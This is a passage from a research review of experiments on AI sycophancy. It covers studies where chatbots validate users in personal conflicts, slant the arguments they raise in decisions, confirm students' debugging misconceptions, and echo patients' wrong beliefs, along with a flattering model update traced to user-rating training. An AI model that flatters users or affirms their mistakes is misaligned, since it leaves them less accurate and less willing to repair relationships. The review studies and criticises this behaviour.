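The label probably made so little difference for two reasons. First, the reply contains arguments, and a reader can find an argument convincing without trusting its source. For example, one sycophantic reply to the pregnancy story says that it is natural to share happy news with close family, which sounds just as reasonable from a chatbot as from a person. Second, a reader can't tell from the label "AI" which way the reply leans. To correct for sycophancy, she would have to know that the assistant tends to take her side.

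Warning people that the assistant tends to side with them doesn't seem to help much either. The sycophancy warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on how much people felt in the right, and they draw the same conclusion about a version that also described the social and personal harms. They also tested a plain notice that the chatbot was an AI, but people chatting with an assistant usually know that already. Experiment 2b was a stronger test because half the participants believed that a person was advising them.

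Participants in 2b who saw the AI as more objective were also more affected by sycophancy, according to the researchers' reply to a critic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). The researchers take this as evidence that appearing objective makes sycophancy more harmful. But they didn't randomly assign people to see the AI as objective. Someone persuaded that she was right will probably also think the AI's reply was fair, so the persuasion could have caused the impression of objectivity. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign participants to be told that the same assistant is either impartial or designed to please.

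### People's own conflicts

For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and asked whether they had experienced something "very similar" to any of four example conflicts. In one, someone went to an ex's art show without telling their partner. In another, someone left a sibling out of a small party. The researchers excluded 881 people who had no similar experience and 32 who failed an attention check, which left 800.

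Participants described their own conflict and sent the assistant eight messages. They could argue with it, ask questions or request a verdict. Both versions of the assistant were instructed to be polite and empathic, and to suggest an action only if the participant asked about one. The disapproving assistant therefore couldn't make participants more willing to apologise by telling them all to do it. The effect on repair probably came mainly from a change in how people saw the conflict, although some participants may have asked whether they should apologise.

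The effect on feeling in the right was half as large as in experiment 2a, and the effect on willingness to repair was about a third as large. A difference of 0.49 would result if about half the participants answered one step lower on each of the three repair questions and the others didn't change their answers. The confidence interval also includes effects smaller than a quarter of a point.

The smaller effects in the live chat make sense because participants remembered what had happened and had often had time to form an opinion about it, whereas a reader of a vignette knows only what is in the story and the reply. The live chat also covered different kinds of conflict, which the researchers had chosen because reasonable people could take either side. We therefore can't attribute the smaller effects to personal involvement alone.

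Adjusting for age, personality, experience with AI and other traits barely changed the results, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. In experiment 2a, people with more positive attitudes to AI came to feel more in the right after a sycophantic reply, but this pattern did not reliably recur in the live chat. These tests show that the effect isn't limited to an obvious vulnerable group, but they are much weaker evidence that everyone is equally affected. If the effect on feeling in the right were 1.25 points for half the participants and 0.81 for the rest, the live-chat experiment would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

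### Who was in the right

Only the vignettes used conflicts in which a crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, but the preprint introduces the results of the live chats as coming from such conflicts too.

Before the live chat, participants wrote a short account of their side of the conflict, but nobody else judged who was at fault. If outsiders had read these accounts and rated this, the researchers could have tested whether the sycophantic assistant made people feel more in the right even when most outsiders thought they were wrong. The outsiders would have heard only one side, but so had the Reddit users who voted on the vignettes.

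In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they also flatter and agree. If a narrator's friends would have supported them, a participant who did the same hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

This criticism affects how to interpret the vignette results, but not the differences in the table. The differences come from randomly assigning people to replies, and would be the same if the Reddit vote had gone the other way. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link. *Science* published a correction to the paper on 10 April 2026, and the main findings were still accepted in the exchange three months later.

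Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and less useful. Experiment 2a gives some evidence that developers can limit this effect. One friendly reply told the narrator of the pregnancy story that the timing was insensitive but that they probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. Among the disapproving replies, the friendly versions scored 0.41 points higher on moral trust than the plain ones. However, people's ratings of quality and their wish to return showed that they still preferred to hear that they were right.

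### Which assistant changed people's minds

Since all three experiments compared approval with disapproval, and participants gave their ratings only afterwards, the differences alone can't show which group had moved.

The group averages give some clues. They can be worked out from the differences and percentages that Cheng and colleagues report.

| | Disapproving | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, experiment 2a | 3.3 | 5.3 |
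| Feeling in the right, live chat | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Willingness to repair, experiment 2a | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Willingness to repair, live chat | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The sycophantic groups in the two experiments felt almost equally in the right. The gap between them and the groups that received disapproval was smaller in the live chat, because people who had heard disapproval of their own behaviour still rated themselves near the middle of the scale, while their counterparts who read vignettes rated themselves well below it. This may be because people accept criticism of a fictional self more easily than criticism of their real one. The conflicts also differed between the experiments, so this comparison is only suggestive.

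The example conflicts in the live chat described unintended harm, and many people think fairly well of their own part in such conflicts. Some of the one-point difference therefore probably came from disapproval, but this is a guess, and a rating before the chat would have been much better evidence.

The sycophantic assistant was much closer to ordinary assistants than the disapproving one was. The researchers checked this by having GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each point in the live-chat conversations. The live chat therefore came close to comparing an ordinary assistant of 2025 with one that condemned every user. The result suggests that people would judge themselves more harshly if their usual assistant became a constant critic, but it is weaker evidence of what they would think if the assistant became neutral.

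### Intentions and apologies

Stanford (2026) said in its announcement of Cheng and colleagues' paper that users became "less empathetic". However, the rating questions in experiment 2a and the live chat measured how much users felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, not empathy. After talking to a sycophantic assistant, the woman who quarrelled with her flatmate over the heating bill might understand why he was annoyed and still see no reason to apologise.

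In the live chat, participants' sense of being in the right changed twice as much as their willingness to repair the relationship. Many people apologise for hurting someone even when they think their decision was reasonable, so a change of opinion needn't lead to an equal change in what they intend to do. Their behaviour may change even less, since people may put off an apology they feel they ought to make, or apologise as soon as they see that a friend is upset, even if they feel they were right.

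The conflicts were also in the past. A participant who left her brother out of a party two years ago may have apologised the next day, and may now disagree that she "should apologize for what happened" because she considers the matter closed. Random assignment should spread such people evenly between the groups, so they don't create a false difference, but they make the answers a poor guide to how many apologies an assistant prevents.

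More willingness to repair isn't always better. The disapproving assistant blamed everyone, so some people who had done nothing wrong may have concluded that they owed an apology or needed to change. The difference of 0.49 points may therefore include unnecessary apologies as well as those that sycophancy discouraged. Researchers can't separate the two without an independent judgement of each conflict.

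A study of whether people actually repair their relationships would need participants whose conflicts were still going on. Researchers could measure how strongly each participant believed they were in the right before the chat, assign them a sycophantic, neutral or disapproving assistant, and ask two weeks later whether they had contacted the other person and what they had said. With both people's consent, researchers could also ask the other person whether the participant had apologised and whether the apology had helped.

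## Measuring decisions and task performance

Experiments that end in a paid choice or a scored piece of work measure behaviour more directly than ratings do. The results of the two main ones seem to conflict. In one, an ordinary, fairly sycophantic assistant moved people away from their initial inclinations. In the other, students who used a sycophantic chatbot to debug programs hardly improved them.

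### Thirty decisions

The first experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, took place in March 2026. Its 1,510 participants, all in the United States, each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Other economists had assembled the set for a different study, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick tasks likely to give a particular result. The decisions included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, working out a tax bill, and choosing how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser.

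Before each decision, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in. For example, when they had $3 and could send part of it to a stranger, the options were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". The study then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with a default assistant or a chat with a more sycophantic one before they made their choice. Each participant went through every condition at least three times, on different tasks.

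The two assistants had the same system prompt, which asked for a friendly conversation with replies of about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The chats lasted three minutes on average, and half used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2. The software supplied an opening message that described the decision and the participant's leaning, and participants edited it in 14% of chats.

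### The gap between the two sides

Polarisation of choices is the gap between the average choices of people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other. For the $3 task, it is the average amount sent by people who leaned towards sending a lot, minus the average sent by people who leaned towards sending little. Conlon and Schwardmann estimate how a chat changes this gap with a regression:

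choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

LeanUp is 1 for people who leaned towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. Chat is 1 if the person talked to the assistant and 0 otherwise. Among people who had no chat, α is the average choice of those who leaned down, and β₀ is the gap between that average and the average choice of those who leaned up. The chat shifts the average choice by β₁ for people who leaned up and by β₂ for people who leaned down, so it changes the gap by β₁ − β₂.

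To combine the tasks, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices for that task in the no-chat condition. In the table, zero is the average for people who leaned down and had no chat.

| Condition | Leaned down | Leaned up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 0 | 1.028 | 1.028 |
| Default assistant | 0.103 | 0.915 | 0.812 |
| More sycophantic assistant | 0.021 | 1.016 | 0.995 |

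The default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.216 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.28), or about a fifth. If the standard deviation in the $3 task were $1, the gap would shrink from $1.03 to $0.81. Each side moved about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other on average. Everyone may have shifted a little, or one person in nine may have shifted by a whole standard deviation.

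The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap by 0.033, which is not significantly different from zero. The interval runs from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04, which rules out all but a very small average polarising effect. The gap was 0.18 wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the default one (p < 0.001), so the extra sycophancy did affect choices, mostly by cancelling the narrowing that the default assistant produced.

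The extra instruction had a much larger effect with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o, which the average doesn't show. Compared with the default version, it left the gap 0.05 wider with GPT-4o and 0.32 wider with GPT-5.2. The gap with the more sycophantic GPT-5.2 was also slightly larger than with no chat, though not significantly. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instruction more closely. If so, newer models could have larger effects when a company tells them to be agreeable, even if their default versions are harmless.

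The results for individual tasks are less certain than the average. The default assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the change was significant at the 10% level. The only marginally significant widening was in how much people would pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between types of task and conclude that the narrowing occurs in both moral and non-moral decisions. But the estimate for the moral tasks alone is a narrowing of 0.07, with an interval from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a chat narrows the gap in moral decisions, which are the most similar to the personal conflicts in other sycophancy research.

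### Counting arguments for and against

The assistant's agreeableness affects how the results should be interpreted, because a neutral assistant could easily have moved people away from their leanings. The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, each favouring one direction. In the counting task, for example, the high hourly pay was a reason to do more and boredom was a reason to do less. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked which considerations the assistant had raised in each conversation.

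The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. Of the considerations it raised, 62% were on the participant's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic assistant. Since participants influence what an assistant talks about, the researchers also rated the default assistant's first replies to the standard opening messages. The difference in those replies was 23 points, so the assistant's slant didn't come only from participants steering the conversation.

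Human raters checked 160 conversations. Two raters agreed 73% of the time on whether the assistant had raised a given consideration, and Claude agreed with the raters 79% of the time. Raters' judgments of flattery were much less consistent, with a correlation of only 0.22. The share of supporting arguments also predicted people's choices better than ratings of agreement or flattery did. Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern for political opinions.

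Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. About 65% of them were less sycophantic than the experiment's default assistant, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic assistant. The results for the default assistant therefore probably didn't depend on it being unusually blunt. But the comparison covers only first replies to a mildly stated leaning. Models may differ more when a user argues back, as in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

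### Whether people chose better

A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. In one published transcript, a participant had to decide how much of $3 to put into a fund shared with two strangers. The fund grew by 20% and was then divided equally among the three, so each dollar he put in returned 40 cents to him. He leaned towards contributing little, but he contributed $1.61 after the default assistant did this arithmetic for him and also mentioned the benefit to the group. His contribution cost him about 97 cents and gave the two strangers about $1.29 together. Whether he chose well depends on how much he cared about them.

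Seven of the 30 tasks had right answers. The table compares each assistant with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors, tasks with right answers | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty, tasks with right answers | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |

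The default assistant made people more accurate, which is the best evidence that it improved their decisions. The more sycophantic assistant seems to have helped too, but adjusting for differences between people and tasks reduces its benefit to 0.04, and it is no longer statistically significant.

In tasks without right answers, Conlon and Schwardmann can judge an assistant only by how much it raises certainty, and their own results give a reason to doubt that measure. The rise in certainty in those tasks was about 50% larger with the more sycophantic assistant than with the default one, but in tasks where accuracy could be checked, accuracy was no better with the more sycophantic assistant. Some of the added certainty probably came from reassurance.

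The last row of the table covers a separate question, in which participants in the $3 task rated how sure they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. The more sycophantic assistant pushed the two sides' answers further apart than no chat did (p < 0.01), even though it left their choices about as far apart as before. A researcher would therefore conclude that this assistant polarised people if they measured only confidence, but not if they measured only choices. This may partly explain why studies of opinions and personal conflicts find larger effects of sycophancy than this study does.

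### Why an agreeable assistant can change people's minds

According to the paper, useful information outweighed the agreement. Suppose a woman leans towards putting most of her $1,000 into shares because they usually earn more, she won't need the money soon and she doesn't mind risk. The assistant mentions those three reasons and adds two against, that shares can fall a lot in a single year and that she can't change the split later. Three of the five arguments support her plan, but she had already thought of those, so the only new ones are against it. If the assistant had mentioned only her own three reasons, she would have learned nothing and probably kept to her plan.

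People may also discount an assistant's praise, and a little flattery may make them more willing to listen to objections. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. The default assistant moved people nearly twice as far when they had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, which offers some support for the role of information, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14).

Conlon and Schwardmann reject three other explanations. One is that people notice the sycophancy and react against it. If so, the more sycophantic assistant should have moved people further from their leanings, but it moved them less.

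Another possible explanation is that a chat gives people more time to think. Time can't be the whole explanation, because chats with the two assistants were equally long but had different effects, and the effects were no larger in tasks that people spent longer on. But it could still be part of it, since people in the no-chat condition went straight to their final choice. Spending three minutes putting a decision into words might bring people closer together even if the assistant contributed nothing. A group that wrote about the decision without an assistant would show how much of the effect comes from this.

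The third is that chatting makes choices more random. This would narrow the gap, especially in the three tasks with only two options, where someone who already intends to follow her leaning can't move further in that direction. When the researchers replaced the choices in these tasks with ratings of certainty, the narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations in a model that adjusted for people and tasks. It remained significant, and more random choices wouldn't have made people more accurate.

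The result surprised specialists. Before seeing it, 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted what a sycophantic chatbot would do in these tasks, and 82.3% wrongly expected it to widen the gap. Only six predicted both that an ordinary chat would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work in the opposite direction. This answers the objection that nobody would have expected harm in these tasks. But the 110 researchers who also made predictions for individual tasks expected only a small widening, averaging 0.08 standard deviations.

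### Demand for the two assistants

If users preferred the more sycophantic assistant, companies would have a reason to build it. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, so everyone had a small incentive to answer honestly.

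Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of 65%, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, and none of them suggests that people wanted more sycophancy than the default assistant provided. The model made a larger difference, as participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

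The default assistant was already sycophantic, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have preferred a less agreeable one. Naveed and Fain also found no preference for extra sycophancy over the default, but their participants clearly disliked the objective assistant. Both results would make sense if companies already set their models close to the level of agreement users like best.

Before each choice, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with an AI. People asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks with right answers, and less often with moral ones. They didn't seek it out where it was more polarising. After talking to the default assistant, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than less frequent users did. But the study didn't assign how often people used AI, and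 frequent users may simply take its advice more seriously.

### How far the result reaches

The participants had little personal investment in the tasks. Few people have a settled view on how many tables of numbers to count for 25 cents each, or tie their self-respect to the answer. Someone who asks whether she treated her flatmate fairly has a history with him and may want to hear that she did nothing wrong. The opening message was also mild, because an assistant can mention other options more easily in reply to "I'm leaning toward" than to "I was right, wasn't I?" The assistant also had little time to build a case, since its replies were two sentences long and the conversation lasted three minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identity or ego.

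In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers.

ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so AI advice could still have reduced donations by as much as a third.

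These averages also can't show polarisation, because opposite shifts by generous and less generous people would cancel out. To test for it, researchers would need to ask every group for an initial preference, including the group without advice, but Maier and colleagues asked only the people who received advice.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. They think the model was accommodating the user's perspective. If they are right, sycophancy may have prevented an effect, because an assistant that recommended giving the full £97 might have led people to give more.

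### Repairing programs with a chatbot that agrees

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, by Jessica Bo and colleagues, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning had a harder task and often began with mistaken ideas about it. They tried to repair two programs that sorted cases into two categories, such as people with high and low incomes. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. One program, for example, had ten times as many examples of one category as of the other and didn't correct for the imbalance.

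Students wrote down what they thought was wrong with a program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot's help. The researchers varied the order and whether each program was paired with the sycophantic chatbot or the less sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In tests with questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the sycophantic chatbot more validating in 90% of comparisons. It found the less sycophantic one more accurate in 68% and the sycophantic one more accurate in 23%.

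The researchers scored each repaired program by its F1 score, which combines how many of the relevant cases a program finds with how many of the cases it picks out are correct. They then expressed the gain as a share of what was possible:

relative improvement = (student's score − starting score) ÷ (fully repaired score − starting score)

If a program started at 0.40 and would reach 0.80 with every error fixed, a student who got it to 0.60 would have a relative improvement of 50%. The average was 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). Students clearly improved their programs less with the sycophantic chatbot, but the size of the difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 17 to 72 percentage points). Scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so much that some students must have made their programs worse.

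To find out why, two researchers divided each session into stretches of work with a single goal and classified how the student had used the chatbot in each. Overreliance, meaning that the student followed bad advice, took up 47% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. Students in both conditions asked questions containing misconceptions about equally often and acted on the chatbot's advice about as often, so the difference came from the advice they received. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code and spent several exchanges trying to make it run.

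The contrast between 47% and 3% partly follows from how Bo and colleagues defined overreliance. They counted a stretch as overreliance if the student raised a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on it. A chatbot that rarely confirms misconceptions can therefore rarely produce overreliance, however much the student trusts it. The two researchers could also tell from the replies which chatbot a student was using. The program scores have neither problem, so they are better evidence of harm.

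Most students didn't recognise the sycophancy. Seven described it, five noticed some other difference, such as in tone or formatting, and twelve noticed none. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but reported that the less sycophantic one had given them more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. They therefore had some sense of the outcome, even though most didn't know the cause. Several blamed the way they had worded their questions.

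Correction didn't always work either. One student insisted that the model wasn't overfitting (learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). When the less sycophantic chatbot explained that it was, he ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with him.

### How both results can be true

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant with no assistant, while Bo and colleagues compared two chatbots, so the experiments answer different questions. Because Bo and colleagues had no group of students working alone, their experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was better or worse than no chatbot. If students working alone would have achieved a relative improvement of 2%, the chatbot helped them slightly, but if they would have achieved 30%, it substantially harmed their performance.

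The two studies agree in direction on the question they share. Extra sycophancy undid most of the default assistant's effect on choices in one study, and most of the benefit students got from a more corrective chatbot in the other. The students' loss was much larger, probably for several reasons. Their sycophantic chatbot supported false claims about the program, while the more sycophantic assistant in the decision tasks mostly gave encouragement and a selective list of reasons. A student who pursued a false idea could also spend most of the session on it. The less sycophantic chatbot also had notes on the students' mistakes, which an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have.

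The tasks also differ in how much a user can learn from an assistant that mostly agrees with her. When a decision has a few sensible reasons on each side, even a slanted list of them is likely to include one she hasn't considered. But when she is wrong about a technical fact, she needs the one piece of information that contradicts her, which a sycophantic assistant tends to leave out. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, a task of this second kind, people who saw random examples found the rule far more often than people with a default chatbot. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on the emails in Naveed and Fain's study, where the writers needed general feedback more than correction of a particular mistake.

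### Overreliance when the assistant repeats the user's mistake

Most research on overreliance concerns advice that doesn't depend on what the user thinks. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, people answered a question, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The paper uses a standard measure:

overreliance = switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ cases where the AI was wrong and had disagreed with the person

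Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower.

This measure counts only cases where the assistant disagrees with the user, so it can't detect the main harm of sycophancy. Suppose a doctor gets 60 out of 100 diagnoses right on her own, and a sycophantic assistant agrees with all 100. There are no disagreements to count, and her 40 mistakes remain. If an independent assistant would have led her to correct 15 of them, the sycophantic one left her with 15 more wrong diagnoses. Researchers can detect that harm only by comparing final accuracy between people who used different assistants.

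Real diagnoses raise the same difficulty. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of the cases that pathologists reviewed with its help. Their final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those cases, but only 12 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Counting all 93 would exaggerate the harm, but the 12 leave out any cases in which the AI's agreement stopped a pathologist from catching a mistake.

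Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied such agreement directly. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. When the AI's figure mirrored a pathologist's own mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, according to the summary in Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*

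Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested 81 people, most of them recruited through the researchers' contacts, on short descriptions of symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a recorded AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their choice. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after a contradiction and in 1.2% after a confirmation. Their confidence rose after confirmation and barely changed after contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

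The researchers didn't score the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show which kind of advice led to better decisions. Suppose half of 100 first diagnoses were wrong, and people responded the same way whether they were right or wrong. An assistant that always agreed would leave at least 49 of the 50 mistakes in place. One that always disagreed would lead people to reconsider about 23 mistakes, but also to abandon about 23 correct diagnoses. Only an assistant whose disagreement depends on the evidence could improve their accuracy.

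Wrong advice that conflicts with a correct judgement can do more visible damage. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An assistant that only repeated the radiologists' own readings would not have caused these errors, but it also couldn't have corrected the radiologists' mistakes.

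The same trade-off appears with language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses made less experienced doctors more accurate, but biased answers from the model removed much of the gain. Specialists didn't improve even with good lists, so a study that tested only specialists would have missed both effects.

Evidence that these models adopt their users' mistakes is easier to find than evidence of how this affects users' decisions. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients wrongly told nine models that they had a particular condition. The models accepted the patient's belief 23.2% of the time on average, sometimes even when the condition didn't exist. In law, *DLawBench* (2026) found that models can adopt a client's unverified version of events and build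 a professional-looking legal argument on it. Neither study had real patients or clients act on the advice. A patient may see a doctor anyway, and a client's lawyer may reject the argument.

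## Measuring trust, preference and dependence

A sycophantic reply probably matters less if the user reads it once and then talks to a friend than if she returns to the same assistant every evening. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure both how people feel about an assistant and what it replaces. Measuring what it replaces is much slower, because it takes weeks to find out whether, for example, a user has stopped phoning her sister.

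The table lists six kinds of measure, from the weakest evidence of dependence to the strongest, and shows how each might apply to the woman who asked an assistant about the heating bill.

| Measure | What a researcher would ask or record | Why a high score might not mean dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Whether she enjoyed the conversation | She may never think of it again |
| Trust | Whether she thinks the assistant is capable and honest | It may deserve her trust |
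| Stated wish to return | Whether she would ask it about another quarrel | Saying yes costs her nothing |
| Choice between assistants | Which of several she picks | She may not want any of them very much |
| Advice sought from AI instead of people | Whether she takes the next quarrel to the assistant or to her sister | Her sister may give worse advice |
| Use that persists or displaces something | Whether she still uses it months later, and what she gave up for it | She may have given up something she doesn't miss |

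Even the last measure doesn't diagnose addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can mean a lot to people, but that the studies don't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Cheng and colleagues' paper has "dependence" in its title, but its only evidence of dependence is that people said they wanted to return.

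### Trust in an assistant that agrees

In all three of their experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of the replies, their trust in the adviser and how likely they were to return to it with similar questions. The trust questionnaire separates performance trust (belief in the adviser's ability) from moral trust (belief in its integrity). The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the sycophantic adviser than for the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

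| Outcome | 2a: vignettes, varying the tone | 2b: vignettes, varying the stated source | 3: live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Performance trust | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Wish to return | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The researchers also express the difference in the wish to return as 13%, which again compares average ratings. In the live chat, the wish to return averaged about 5.3 with the sycophantic assistant and 4.7 with the disapproving one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so even people whose assistant disapproved of them leaned towards using it again.

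Trust ratings are a poor guide to how much an assistant influences people. In experiment 2b, believing that a person had written the reply raised moral trust by 1.09 points, more than sycophancy did, but it didn't make the reply detectably more persuasive.

Agreement can also reduce trust when it comes with praise. Sun and co-author Ting Wang varied praise and agreement separately in an experiment where people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant. When the assistant kept a factual tone, people found it more authentic and trusted it more if it moved towards their opinion than if it stayed balanced. When it praised them, moving towards their opinion made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. Perhaps people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but suspect a motive when an assistant both flatters them and changes its mind to match theirs.

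The invented trust ratings below show how easily a study could miss this pattern.

| Tone | Stays balanced | Moves towards the user's opinion | Effect of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.4 | 4.9 | +0.5 |
| Praising | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.4 |

People trust an assistant more when it agrees with them without flattery. This case worries Sun and Wang most because users are less likely to notice it, and some analyses would miss it. Averaged over the two tones, moving towards the user's opinion raises trust by only 0.05, so a researcher might conclude that agreement doesn't affect trust. Comparing only the praising assistant that agrees (4.7) with the factual one that stays balanced (4.4) might instead lead a researcher to conclude that sycophancy increases trust.

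The size of the difference between the two effects is uncertain, because with 224 people in four groups its margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way. But Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiment 2a. Sycophantic replies scored 0.61 points higher on moral trust than disapproving ones when the tone was plain, but only 0.04 points higher when the tone was that of a close friend. The difference between the two tones was only just significant.

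People may also lose trust when they can see that the assistant is wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a language model. One group's model agreed with users' beliefs even when those beliefs were false. This group relied on the model only 58% of the time, and their stated trust in it fell during the task, while the other group's trust rose. Users would find it much harder to notice that an assistant is wrong about who was at fault in a quarrel.

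### Wanting to return

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results could mean that participants wanted to return to the sycophantic assistant or that they wanted to avoid the disapproving one. An experiment that also includes a default assistant helps separate these possibilities.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, summarises an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in October 2026. The 438 participants each picked a problem from their own relationships and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an unmodified popular model. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. The unmodified model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

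People who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. Hall and Hart take this as a sign of greater mental effort. It may be, but people also have more to answer when a chatbot keeps objecting, and their feeling that they had learned more doesn't show that they did. The experiment didn't test whether anyone made a better decision about the relationship. Lee gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how close the default and validating chatbots were.

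How much users like an assistant is weak evidence that they depend on it, but it matters because companies use such preferences to train their models. According to Lee, OpenAI attributed the excessive flattery of its withdrawn GPT-4o update partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Through such training, a small preference for agreement can affect hundreds of millions of people, including those who would have been happy with a blunter assistant.

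### Choosing between assistants

A choice is better evidence of preference than a rating because people have to give up the other options. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each describe a personal situation and discuss it with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. The assistants were labelled only A, B and C, and appeared in random order. After three exchanges with each, participants chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

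People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance with three assistants. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective. Many people therefore seem to choose the sycophantic assistant for how the conversation feels.

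Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that extra sycophancy slightly lowered demand when choices had a small chance of taking effect. The results may differ mainly because the teams compared the sycophantic assistant with different alternatives. The invented averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how likely people would be to return to each assistant if companies had already set their assistants near the level of agreement people like best.

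| Assistant | Wish to return |
|---|---|
| Disapproving | 4.7 |
| Neutral | 5.0 |
| Default | 5.4 |
| More sycophantic | 5.3 |

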